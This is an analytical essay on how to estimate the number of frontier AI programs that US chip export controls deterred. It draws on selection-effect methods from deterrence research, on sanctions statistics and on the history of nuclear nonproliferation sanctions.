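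*Global Economic Sanctions* (Drezner 2024), a review of two decades of further research, concludes that economic coercion is more effective than scholars used to believe, and that its side effects are far greater than they understood. But even the data on threats leave out the actors of most interest here. US law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorists or tests a nuclear device. TIES includes a country under such a law only if it breaks the law. Morgan and colleagues write that counting every country that complies as a success would "vastly overstate the effectiveness of threats". They are surely right that most countries never meant to do these things, but the rule also leaves out any country that did mean to and decided against it.

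### Why credible threats can look ineffective

Researchers studying military deterrence ran into the same difficulty earlier. In the 1980s, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which one country threatened another and a third promised to defend it, and judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. Both pairs used the same definition of deterrence and attributed their disagreement to how they read the historical evidence.

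Fearon (2002) offers a better explanation in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*. He distinguishes general deterrence, which keeps a country from starting a crisis, from immediate deterrence, which is meant to stop a challenger that has already started one. Historians can count crises only in the second case. If everyone expects the defender to fight, opportunists don't start anything, and the only remaining challengers are those that want the prize badly enough to risk a war. The defender's threat then fails even though it is entirely believable, because the challenger had already taken it into account. If nobody expects much resistance, opportunists do start crises, but they back down as soon as the defender resists, even when it is probably bluffing.

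Lebow and Stein excluded most of the crises in which they doubted that one side or the other was serious. By Fearon's reasoning, this left the most determined challengers, so they should have expected deterrence to have a low success rate.

He compares two crises that Germany helped to start. In 1903, Germany was using gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts and did not expect the United States to object. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a fleet in the Caribbean and hinted at force, and Germany accepted arbitration, though it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In 1914, German leaders backed Austria's ultimatum to Serbia knowing that Russia might well fight. Russia's mobilization was a far more credible threat than Roosevelt's hints, but it did not deter Germany or Austria.

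In any single crisis, a more believable threat is still more likely to work. The reversal appears only across crises with different kinds of challenger. Fearon's statistical tests gave mixed support. As he expected, threats failed more often when the defender was an ally or neighbor of the threatened country, but they unexpectedly succeeded more often when the two countries traded heavily.

Chip controls could produce the same pattern. If developers expect Washington to enforce the controls halfheartedly, many will start frontier programs, including some with only a mild interest. Those mildly interested developers will drop out when chips turn out to be hard to get, and the controls will seem to work. If developers expect strict enforcement instead, the mildly interested ones will never start. The rest will have planned for the shortage and will carry on, so the controls will seem to fail.

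There are statistical methods for dealing with selection, and Irfan Nooruddin applied one to sanctions in the same year as Fearon's paper. But Signorino and Tarar (2006), working with data from two earlier studies of such crises, found that the standard methods rest on the doubtful assumption that the chance of war steadily rises or steadily falls as each factor increases. For many factors, it does neither. Fearon advises studying the selection directly, by tracing the choices that "make cases of nothing into cases of something".

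### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose 40 states could each build a frontier AI program, and their desire for one is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A program is expensive enough that only states with a desire above 60 start one, so there are 16 programs. If the United States announces penalties that raise the threshold to 80, only eight states start one. One of those eight later quits under pressure.

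An analyst who looks up the programs will find eight, of which the penalties stopped one. That is a success rate of 12.5%, close to the three in 22 that Miller found for nuclear programs already under way. In fact, the penalties prevented eight programs and ended a ninth. (Scarcer or more expensive chips would raise the threshold in the same way, so the example also covers controls that apply whatever the buyer does.)

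A second world also has 40 states, but their desire runs only from 0 to 75. The United States announces the same penalties, but nobody takes them seriously, so the threshold stays at 60. One-fifth of the states are above it, so eight start, and one later quits. These counts are the same as before, but this time the penalties kept no state from starting.

There are other alternatives besides the twin world. If desire runs from 0 to 80 and the penalties raise the threshold from 60 to 64, eight states start programs instead of ten, so the penalties prevented two. The controls could even have backfired. Suppose desire runs from 0 to about 67, and states are so worried about depending on American chips that the threshold falls from 60 to about 53. Eight states start programs, but only four would have done so without the controls.

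| Range of desire | Threshold without and with penalties | Programs without penalties | Programs with penalties | Programs that later end | Effect on the number of programs started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 60, then 80 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 8 prevented |
| 0 to 80 | 60, then 64 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 prevented |
| 0 to 75 | 60, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 1 | None |
| 0 to about 67 | 60, then about 53 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 provoked |

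The fourth and fifth columns contain everything in the analyst's records, and they are the same in every row. Selection therefore explains how the controls could have succeeded without the records showing it, but it doesn't show that they did. A supporter who answers every smuggling case by citing unseen deterred programs is describing the first row without giving any reason to prefer it to the third. A critic who cites the one success in eight hasn't ruled out the first row either, because that figure fits it equally well.

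An analyst could tell the two worlds apart by measuring how much each state wanted a program, but not by learning more about how the eight programs ended. In the first world, all eight states that start a program have a desire above 80, and another eight, between 60 and 80, hold back because of the penalties. In the twin world, the states that start one are all between 60 and 75, and every state above 60 has a program. The measure of desire has to come from something other than whether the state started a program, or the reasoning is circular.

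## Listing possible programs and correcting for those that never began

To count the frontier AI programs that the controls prevented, an analyst needs a list of the states and companies that could have started one. Epidemiologists measure how often a disease strikes by dividing the number of patients by the number of people who could have caught it, whom they call the population at risk. For frontier AI, the population at risk is every actor that had the means and a reason to start a program, whether or not it did. An analyst who makes the list too short will miss actors that the controls deterred, but adding countries that were never going to build anything makes them look like possible successes.

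### Who belongs on the list

Political scientists who study revolutions and wars have the same difficulty. To learn why revolutions happen, they have to compare countries that had one with countries that didn't, but most countries in most years were not close to having one. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to include a case without the outcome only if the outcome was possible there.

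The list of possible programs should include actors with enough money, electricity and skilled researchers to build frontier AI, though it can leave out those with no motive. Access to advanced chips should not be a test, even though every program needs them, because excluding actors without chips would exclude those that the controls had stopped. Existing computing power is a bad test for the same reason. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI. This doesn't show that nobody else could have built a program, because some other actors may have so little compute partly because of the controls.

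Motive is harder to measure than money. The analyst should measure it before October 2022 where possible, because the controls may have created some of governments' current interest. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Other powers responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and a restored version of Russia's GLONASS. In 2026, a government that came to want its own frontier model because the United States could deny it access looks the same as one that had always wanted a model.

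The analyst should also list actors year by year and count each one only in the years when it could have started a program. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the cost rises about 43-fold in three years, so a company that could afford to train a frontier model in 2021 may have been unable to by 2024, regardless of US chip export controls.

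All these tests require a cutoff, and no formula supplies it. Mahoney and Goertz say that the analyst must "decide and justify" the point at which the outcome becomes possible. *Appendix F*, a methods note in a book about government intervention driven by economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, objects that any such choice is subjective and open to dispute. When the study set the cutoff at each variable's median and then at its average, hardly any cases dropped out either way, probably because it had already limited its cases by sector and size.

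*Appendix F* also argues that keeping irrelevant cases does little harm, since they only make a real relationship look weaker. That may be true when a researcher is looking for a correlation, but not when the goal is to count prevented programs, because every actor that could never have started a program adds one to the count of programs the controls might have prevented.

### National programs outside the United States and China

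The six national or regional AI efforts that Woodward and Rogoyski describe as of mid-2026 show how much the cutoff matters. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion toward 2,200 megawatts of data centers. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. India is concentrating on models for its own languages, and Japan on a limited domestic fallback. Kenya offers geothermal power to foreign partners who build data centers there.

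They also put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips, which they call the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion, and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. They put the cost of adapting an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, to a national language at less than $10 million. The table applies five possible cutoffs to the six efforts. The judgment of who could afford a cluster is rough and based on the size of each economy.

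| Cutoff | Efforts that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Could adapt an open-weight model to national needs | All six | 6 |
| Could pay for one cluster of 100,000 chips | UAE, Saudi Arabia, EU, India, Japan | 5 |
| Has announced plans that would hold a cluster of that size | UAE, Saudi Arabia, EU | 3 |
| Has announced more than one gigawatt of data centers | UAE, Saudi Arabia | 2 |
| Is on a credible path to independent frontier capability | None | 0 |

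The European Union fails the fourth test because five gigafactories would together need at most about 900 megawatts. The zero in the last row is Woodward and Rogoyski's own conclusion. It is a reasonable answer to their question of whether a country could free itself from American suppliers, but it would be a poor way to define the population at risk. They reach it partly because even the richest of these programs depend on American chips and the conditions attached to them. An analyst who disqualifies actors for depending on American chips has decided, before looking at any evidence, that the controls deterred no one.

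The first row, by contrast, counts too many governments. Adapting somebody else's model is not a frontier program, and most of the world's governments could do it. The third and fourth rows depend on plans made after the controls began, and the controls may have influenced those plans. The ability to pay for a cluster is the best of the five tests for this purpose, though the analyst would still have to check whether a country has enough electricity and researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski think the supply of researchers is a severe constraint, because countries starting from little or nothing can't hire a research workforce on a national scale.

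These six are only examples. Anyone compiling a full list would also have to consider Britain, South Korea and Canada, among others, and decide whether to count the European Union as one actor or several, since France might start a program without its neighbors. They should also record how tightly the controls restricted each actor. Japan could buy chips that a company in Beijing could not, so we can learn very little about the controls from the absence of a Japanese frontier program.

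The same procedure works for Chinese companies, the main targets of the controls. The analyst could list every Chinese company whose revenue, engineering staff and data centers in September 2022 would have supported a frontier program, including any that later gave up frontier training. A second list with a lower revenue cutoff would show how much the answer depends on the cutoff. Publishing both lists before checking which companies started programs would make it harder to choose the cutoff that gives the preferred result.

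### Two equations for one record

Analysts can't avoid the problem of missing programs by making claims only about those that exist, as Signorino (2002) explains in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*. Suppose determined developers are more likely both to start a program and to keep up when chips run short. Where chips are scarcest, only the most determined will start. Their determination will make up for some of the shortage, so the analyst will underestimate how much the shortage harms even the programs in the sample.

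The economist James Heckman devised the best-known repair in the 1970s. It uses one equation for whether an actor starts and another for how its program turns out:

- Selection: the actor starts if a + bX + U > 0.
- Outcome: Y = c + dZ + V, which the analyst observes only if the actor starts.

X stands for measured facts that affect the decision to start, such as the company's revenue, and Z for measured facts that affect the outcome, such as how many chips it can get. Y could be how many months the company's models trail the world's best. The analyst estimates a, b, c and d from the data. U and V stand for all unmeasured factors, and the method assumes they follow a bell curve.

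Rho (ρ), the correlation between U and V, lies between −1 and 1. If rho is zero, the unmeasured reasons for starting are unrelated to how programs turn out, and the analyst can safely study the starters alone. If determination makes a developer both more likely to start and quicker to catch up, rho is negative, because a high U goes with a shorter lag.

Heckman's method first estimates the selection equation, then uses it to estimate U for each actor that started. The expected U is φ(a + bX) / Φ(a + bX), where φ is the height of the bell curve at a + bX and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A developer whose measured advantages gave it an 84% chance of starting did not need unusual determination, so its expected U is only 0.29 standard deviations above average. For a developer that had a 16% chance and started anyway, expected U is 1.53 standard deviations above average.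 On average, V is proportional to expected U and to rho, so the analyst adds expected U to the outcome equation as an extra variable, which removes the selection bias from the other estimates.

In practice, the method needs a variable that affects whether an actor starts but has no direct effect on the outcome. Without one, the analyst calculates the correction from facts that are already in the outcome equation. The analyst can then separate the effect of selection from the direct effect of those facts only by assuming that determination follows an exact bell curve, and nobody knows whether it does.

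Few factors in frontier AI affect whether a program starts without also affecting how well it does. Cheap electricity makes a developer more likely to start, but it also lets the developer train longer. A head of state's enthusiasm would help start a program and would also help keep it funded when chips ran short. Budget timing looks more promising. A ministry that had to set its five-year research budget in the summer of 2022 decided before the controls, while one that did so the next spring already knew about them. But the earlier ministry also had a few more months to buy chips freely, so even budget timing may affect how well the program does.

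### Yes-or-no outcomes and small samples

When the outcome is a yes or no, as it often is, researchers use the censored probit. Examples are whether a program survives the controls or whether a country gives in to sanctions. The selection equation stays the same, and the outcome is "yes" if c + dZ + V is above zero. Researchers estimate both equations together, rather than in two steps, by searching for the values of a, b, c, d and rho that make the observed record most probable.

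Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, tested two ways of correcting for selection when outcomes are yes-or-no. They generated 500 artificial samples of 1,000 subjects, of whom about 64% were selected, and set the true value of the parameter d to 0.75. Estimates that ignored selection averaged 0.73. Heckman's two-step correction made the estimate worse, averaging 0.82, while estimating the selection and outcome equations together gave 0.75.

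That result favors the censored probit, but the test conditions were favorable too. The artificial data fit the model exactly, and each equation had only one measured variable, which varied widely between subjects. When Freedman and Sekhon cut that variation to a tenth in a closely related model, the estimates were inaccurate even with 1,000 subjects, and standard software often stopped before finding the best answer. More fundamentally, they question what justifies assuming that people and governments behave as a probit equation describes.

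Their results allow a rough estimate of how well the censored probit would work on frontier AI. With 1,000 subjects and a true rho of 0.6, the estimates of rho had a standard deviation of 0.16. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 40 capable actors it would be about five times as large, or 0.8. Since rho can only lie between −1 and 1, an estimate with that much error would be almost useless. The real error could be larger still, because the square-root rule is unreliable in samples this small.

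### A test on American sanctions

*Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin 2002) applied the censored probit to American sanctions since 1945. It paired the United States with every other state in each year. The selection equation covered 3,783 such pairings, and the outcome equation covered the 204 in which sanctions were in force. Rho was −0.849, with a standard error of 0.127. The estimate is more than six times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The unmeasured factors that led the United States to impose sanctions also made those sanctions less likely to succeed.

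The threat game predicts this, since targets willing to give in tend to do so before sanctions begin. Correcting for selection also changed other results. For instance, the estimated effect of the sanctions' cost on their success fell by about half.

Nooruddin found that the larger the American share of a state's trade, the less likely the United States was to sanction it. He had expected the opposite, because the United States has more leverage over states that depend heavily on trade with it. He suggests that such states may give in to a mere threat, or that they may be too valuable to the American economy to punish. The absence of sanctions is a hidden success under the first explanation, but not under the second, because there was never a threat. The same ambiguity would arise with any government that depends on American chips and has no frontier program.

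Drezner raised two objections to the study. First, the model has no threat stage, so it can't distinguish a state that gave in to a threat from one that never had a quarrel with Washington. A strongly negative rho is therefore consistent with effective threats but isn't evidence that any state yielded to one. Second, Drezner argued that Nooruddin confused success with duration by counting a success only in the last year of a sanction. A successful ten-year embargo appears in the data as nine failures followed by a success, and the embargoes of Cuba and North Korea, which had no end in sight, add a failure every year. Drezner thought this made the results extremely sensitive to a few such cases.

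Nooruddin used years as his unit of analysis because a government decides each year whether to keep its sanctions, and because two sets of sanctions against one country, like those against Brazil in the 1970s, are hardly independent. He also adjusted his standard errors for repeated observations of the same target. This makes the uncertainty more realistic, but a few very long embargoes can still skew the estimates.

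The study has another weakness that matters for anyone who wants to copy it. Nooruddin put three variables in the selection equation that he left out of the outcome equation: whether the target was in the Western Hemisphere, whether it was a major power, and whether it belonged to the Soviet bloc. This assumes that these variables affected whether the United States imposed sanctions but not whether the sanctions worked. That is hard to believe of the Soviet bloc, whose members could turn to Moscow for trade and aid. Nooruddin did include a separate variable for help from a powerful ally, but it may not capture all the help the bloc provided.

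He also included every state in every year, which goes against the rule Mahoney and Goertz proposed two years later. He acknowledged that the United States has no reason to sanction a country that has done nothing to offend it, and that a narrower list would be better in principle. But American sanctions had such varied purposes that he saw no good way to choose which countries to include. An analyst of chip controls can narrow the list more easily, because a frontier program has known requirements. The drawback is that the resulting list contains dozens of actors instead of thousands of pairings.

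### Actors that anticipate the response

The two-equation models have another limitation, which is that they treat the decision to start as a simple sum of influences. In the threat game, by contrast, that decision depends on the response the actor expects. Signorino builds that expectation into the selection equation. Suppose a developer thinks the United States will tighten the controls with probability p if it starts a program. The developer starts if

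p × (value if the controls tighten) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't) + U > value of not starting.

The analyst derives p, rather than choosing it, from a second equation that describes the American decision in terms of what Washington gains and loses by tightening export controls.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program is worth 60 to a developer if the controls stay as they are and −30 if they tighten, while not starting is worth zero. Leaving U aside, if p, the probability of tightening, is 0.5, the program's expected value is 15 and the developer starts. If p rises to 0.8, the expected value is −12 and the developer does not start. Another developer, with enough stored chips to gain 60 either way, would start at either value of p. An ordinary selection equation changes both developers' scores by the same amount when p rises, so it does not capture why only one of them changes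 its decision.

Signorino tested how much this matters on artificial samples of 2,000 cases in which the actors anticipated each other and their unmeasured motives were correlated. He analyzed the samples with an ordinary censored probit, which allows for the correlation but ignores the anticipation, and with a strategic model that does the reverse. The strategic model did better in most conditions, and its errors were surprisingly small even when the correlation was very high. The probit did better only when the actors were almost completely uncertain about each other's preferences.

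The ordinary model also tended to estimate rho as too close to zero when the actors knew each other's preferences well, and its estimates varied widely from sample to sample. The exact size of Nooruddin's −0.849 is therefore uncertain, because governments try to anticipate each other in sanctions disputes. Signorino and Tarar argue more generally that researchers usually describe deterrence as strategic but test it with statistical methods that don't account for strategic behavior.

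In theory, a strategic model suits the chip controls best, because developers have had to guess what the rules would be in two years. But its data requirements are also the hardest to meet, because the analyst has to measure what each outcome is worth to each side and observe enough American decisions to estimate p. More data on developers cannot make up for having too few of those decisions. Each rule change affected nearly all Chinese developers at once, so the record contains only a handful of separate American decisions, from two administrations with different aims.

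The sequence of decisions also has no natural starting point. Before a government decides whether to start a frontier program, it has already decided how many engineers to train and how many power stations to build, and those earlier decisions determine which governments are in a position to consider a program. Signorino notes that the same criticism applies to any earlier starting point, but he regards the resulting bias as a matter of degree. For the chip controls, October 2022 is a sensible starting point if the analyst takes each actor's means and motives as they stood then.

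### Ranges instead of estimates

When data are missing, the economist Charles Manski proposed working out the whole range of answers that the known facts allow, instead of assuming a bell curve to get a single number. Each further assumption may narrow the range, and readers who reject an assumption can use the wider range from before it was added.

In an invented case, 12 actors are capable of starting a frontier program and three have done so. Without the controls, there could have been anywhere from zero to 12 programs, so the controls may have prevented as many as nine or provoked all three. If we assume that the controls never encourage anyone to start, the three existing programs would have begun anyway, and the controls prevented between zero and nine others.

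Suppose a closer look shows that four of the nine actors without programs lacked the electricity or talent to run one, regardless of the rules on chips. Those four should not have been on the list, and removing them leaves a range of zero to five without any statistical analysis.

A comparison group could turn the range into a single estimate. Suppose four of ten comparable actors started programs where no controls applied. At that rate, about 4.8 of the 12 would have started programs without the controls. Only three did, so the controls prevented about two programs.

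This estimate is valid only if the analyst drew up both lists in the same way. If the ten include some actors without enough electricity or talent, as the original 12 did, then two is the right figure. But if all ten had both, the analyst should compare them with only the eight of the original 12 that also had both. Applying the 40% rate to those eight gives 3.2 expected programs. Three of the eight have programs, so the controls prevented almost none. Applying the rate only to the five without programs would again give two, but this would be a mistake because the 3.2 expected programs include the three that exist.

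Ten actors are also too few to establish a rate. With four starts out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. For the original 12, the result could be anything from one or two provoked programs to six prevented ones. That covers the whole range of zero to five, so the estimate of two doesn't rule out anything the range allowed.

Finding comparable actors would be even harder. American allies could buy chips fairly freely, but an ally that expects to keep using American models has less reason to train its own than a rival that might lose access. If few allies start frontier programs, that may be weak evidence of what Chinese companies would have done with the same chips.

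The assumption that controls never encourage anyone to start a program is also doubtful, given what happened with satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the United States cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. If the analyst drops the assumption, the range for the eight actors with electricity and talent runs from three programs provoked to five prevented. Start dates can narrow the range again. If two of the three programs began before October 2022, the controls can have provoked at most one.

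Ranges like these count programs, so they leave out any reduction in a program's size, as when an actor builds a small cluster instead of a large one. For existing Chinese labs, that reduction may be the more important effect. An analyst can set a similar range for it, from zero to the difference between what the lab has and the most it could have afforded, but the upper end will often be too high to be of much use.

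There are so few frontier programs that the evidence on who started one can support little more than a dated list and a range. An estimate of rho for frontier AI would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. The strategic model is still useful for deciding which actors to investigate, because it identifies those ambitious enough to consider a program and dependent enough on American chips to be deterred. Where the rules changed for some actors and not others, comparisons before and after the change can also help. One such method is synthetic control, which compares an affected actor with a weighted mix of unaffected ones.

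With so few actors, evidence about one of them narrows the estimate more than it would in a large sample. In the invented case, if we still assume that the controls encouraged nobody, they prevented between zero and five programs. If internal documents show that two of the five remaining actors dropped a funded plan because they expected too few chips, the range narrows to between two and five. If the documents also show that the other three never considered a program, the number is exactly two.

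## What nuclear sanctions show about programs that never began

Political scientists have tried to measure how many nuclear weapons programs the threat of sanctions prevented. Nicholas Miller counted only three successes in 22 episodes of American sanctions against programs already under way. But in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argued that the policy worked well on countries that never started a program because they expected sanctions. He tested this without having to identify those countries, and other scholars have since questioned both the test and his explanation.

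### How the threat became credible

Before the mid-1960s, the United States gave European allies substantial control over American nuclear weapons and considered helping France acquire its own. *Stopping the Bomb* (Miller 2018) traces the shift toward opposing new nuclear powers to nuclear tests by China in 1964 and India in 1974, which made American officials fear that other countries would follow. In 1963, US intelligence judged that India probably wouldn't start a weapons program in response to a Chinese test. A year later, after the test, it put the chances at better than even.

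After India's test, Congress wrote penalties into law. Amendments passed in 1976 and 1977 cut economic and military aid to countries that traded in certain equipment for making bomb fuel. A 1978 act made nuclear exports conditional on the buyer accepting safeguards, including inspections, at all its nuclear facilities. A law makes a threat more believable because a president who wants to spare a friendly government has to waive the penalty rather than quietly do nothing. Outsiders could also often see when a country did something the laws penalized, such as ordering a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

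In Miller's theory, a threat of sanctions deters a country that believes the threat and depends on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. The country believes the threat either because American law commits the government to act or because the United States has actually imposed sanctions. Other factors may matter too, but Miller argues that a country in this position is less likely to start a program than it would otherwise be.

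The threat of sanctions does little to deter a country unless punishment is likely and the country would lose a lot from it. Suppose two countries each value a bomb at 40, but one would lose 100 if the United States cut it off and the other would lose only 5. If new laws raise the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.6, the first country's expected loss rises from 10 to 60, which is more than the bomb is worth to it, so it gives up the idea. The second country's expected loss rises only from 0.5 to 3, so it goes ahead.

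### A test that doesn't need a list of deterred countries

Miller's statistical test covers countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. It asks whether dependence on the United States made a country less likely to start a program after 1976 than it had before. In simplified form, the chance of starting depends on

a + b × dependence + c × after + d × (dependence × after),

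where "after" is 1 for years after 1976 and 0 for earlier years. The number b measures how much dependence mattered before the threat was credible, and b + d measures how much it mattered afterward. Anything that affected all countries alike, such as a worldwide loss of interest in the bomb, goes into c. If the threat deterred dependent countries, d should be negative.

For example, suppose dependent and insulated countries each started ten programs per thousand country-years before 1976. If the dependent countries' rate then fell to two while the insulated countries' stayed at ten, d would be negative, and the threat would be a plausible explanation. If both rates fell to two, c would capture the drop, and none of it would be attributed to the threat.

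Miller's (2014) dissertation reports that, as he expected, dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, and that deterrence by sanctions accounts for most of the decline in new programs. Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, counts nearly a dozen countries that started programs between 1960 and 1980 and only two since, Iran and Iraq. If "nearly a dozen" means 11, and new programs were equally likely in both periods, a drop at least as large as 11 to 2 would happen by chance about 1% of the time. So the decline is probably real, but these counts don't show what caused it.

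The sample contains thousands of country-years but so few program starts that reclassifying one or two could change the estimate. North Korea began building the reactor that produced its plutonium around 1980, close to the dividing line in the Brown count. Counting it as a later start would support Miller's argument, because North Korea had little to lose from American sanctions. Discovering even one secret program in a country closely aligned with the United States would weaken that argument.

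The three successes in 22 cases are consistent with Miller's account, in which dependent countries don't start nuclear programs, so only insulated countries are left to sanction. But they are also consistent with sanctions never deterring anybody, so the evidence for deterrence has to come from d.

### Countries with nuclear power stations

Analysts long expected countries with nuclear power to be more likely to seek the bomb, because they have trained engineers and reactors that produce plutonium. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that they were not significantly more likely to do so. He lists 28 countries that had finished or unfinished power reactors and didn't pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries that pursued them from 1954 to 2009, only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars disagree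 about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

Miller argues that a nuclear power program gives a country something to lose as well as the ability to build weapons. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. A government caught working on a bomb therefore risked losing the fuel for its power stations.

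This comparison is better evidence about dependence in general than about American threats. Seven of the 28 countries were Soviet allies, which had little to lose from American sanctions. Miller notes that the Soviet Union used its own fuel supplies and inspections to control its clients' nuclear programs. Some of the other countries, such as Belgium and Slovenia, may never have wanted a bomb.

A government can also avoid the leverage and much of the scrutiny by doing without power reactors. In June 1983, the CIA reported that it had found no identifiable nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and that Iraq's chances of getting a weapon by the 1990s depended critically on obtaining a reactor from abroad. Iraq instead acquired the technology to enrich uranium, largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1990–91 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its program.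 If credible threats push some governments into secrecy, and a few of them give up before anyone finds out, Miller's data will wrongly count those few as deterred from starting.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both depended heavily on the United States and still started weapons programs. According to Miller, this was because they started before the laws of the late 1970s and didn't expect to be punished. The punishment, or the threat of it, was new information when it came, and they gave in. Matthew Fuhrmann, writing in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, compares this to the stock market. Prices may barely move when the Federal Reserve announces an interest-rate change that investors expected, but a surprise can move them a lot.

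Between 1974 and 1976, the United States pressed South Korea to stop seeking nuclear weapons. It opposed the sale of reprocessing technology to the country and pushed it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) explains that this pressure did not end South Korean interest in a bomb. President Jimmy Carter had campaigned on withdrawing American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist told the US ambassador that one way to keep the country from seeking its own bomb was to give it the same nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had that protection. The ambassador complained to Washington of "ignorance at very senior government levels of either costs or risks" in a weapons program. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea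 continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s.

If the ambassador was right, senior South Korean officials didn't understand what penalties another attempt might bring, even though their country had just been through an American campaign against its program. That would be some evidence against Miller's argument, because a penalty can't deter officials who don't know about it. But the ambassador was describing 1977, when the threat was new, so they may have learned about it later.

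Taiwan is one of the main examples in Miller's dissertation of a dependent government that underestimated the risk of sanctions and stopped its weapons program once the threat became credible. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that Taiwan may not have stopped sooner because it believed the threats but expected the United States to abandon it even if it complied, or because it thought it could keep its work secret. If Taiwan expected to be abandoned either way, even a credible threat could not have deterred it, because stopping would not have avoided the penalty.

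Lanoszka adds that both governments returned to suspicious nuclear activity after the United States had punished them. They still wanted to keep the option of a bomb open, so it is less likely that they would have stopped without pressure. Because neither ended up with a bomb despite that interest, their cases are better evidence of deterrence than the absence of a program in a country that may never have wanted one. Lanoszka cautions, however, that the state of South Korea's program made it an easy target, so the same pressure might not have stopped a more advanced one.

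### Other changes in the same decade

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line of 1976. Fuhrmann wonders whether the treaty caused some of the change that Miller attributes to American law, since it may have discouraged even countries that hadn't joined. Adding a variable for all years after 1970 would hardly help separate the two effects, because it would overlap so much with the variable for years after 1976.

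Miller accounted for whether each country had ratified the treaty, and found that both ratification and dependence on the United States reduced the odds of pursuing weapons. He also notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not, so the treaty's existence wasn't enough to stop new programs. But South Korea and South Africa did not ratify it at first, so their programs are weak evidence of how well the treaty restrained its members. It may also have become more effective as more countries joined. Miller acknowledges this, but says the United States deserves some of the credit because it helped create the treaty and pressed countries to ratify it.

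Macdonald raises a similar problem with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also dates from the mid-1970s. Miller replies that limits on supply can't explain why no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a program since the late 1970s, while several others have. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers all belonged to the group, so its rules should have affected countries on both sides. This argument is good but not conclusive, because countries that openly bought nuclear technology from Western companies were more exposed to the group's rules than countries like Iraq and North Korea, which did much of their work in secret. The rules could therefore have restrained American allies more even if nobody feared sanctions.

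Andrew Coe, also in the roundtable, argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In work with Jane Vaynman, he describes a bargain between the superpowers. If the United States let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would do the same for its own, and both would lose influence without gaining much advantage. Each therefore restrained its own side. Miller disputes parts of their history, including the importance they give to France's bomb. But if the Soviet Union did keep its allies from starting programs, Miller's estimate of deterrence would be too small. The test counts those allies as insulated from the United States, so Soviet restraint would shrink the difference between dependent and insulated countries. The bargain also dates from the 1960s, so it doesn't readily explain a change after 1976.

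Alliances are harder to rule out as the reason a country never started a nuclear program. Miller counts American troops and military aid as forms of dependence, because a country fears losing them. But they also make a country feel safer, so it has less need for a bomb. Lanoszka thinks this reassurance matters a great deal, and that allies become interested in nuclear weapons when they expect the United States to withdraw many of its troops.

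Alliances alone did not keep American allies from considering the bomb before 1976. More than half of the roughly 30 countries that have ever considered nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of 14 NATO allies had considered them, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. But the value of American protection also changed over time. Carter canceled his planned withdrawal of troops from South Korea within a few years of the new sanctions laws. The threat of punishment and the promise of protection both became more credible at about the same time, so it's difficult to say which kept South Korea from trying again.

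Lanoszka also objects that the United States dealt with South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have learned much from either case. That weakens Miller's claim that imposing sanctions on some countries warned the rest, but not his claim about the laws, which were public. Their views are otherwise close. Lanoszka agrees that it is easier to deter interest in nuclear weapons than to end it, and thinks that economic and technological leverage gives the United States its best chance of stopping an ally that has already begun a weapons program.

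The timing of the laws could also explain the decline. Congress passed them after a run of new programs, when many of the aligned countries that most wanted a bomb may already have started working on one. If so, most of the remaining countries wanted one less, and the number of new programs in aligned countries would have fallen even without the threat of sanctions. The relapses in South Korea and Taiwan suggest that some demand remained, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

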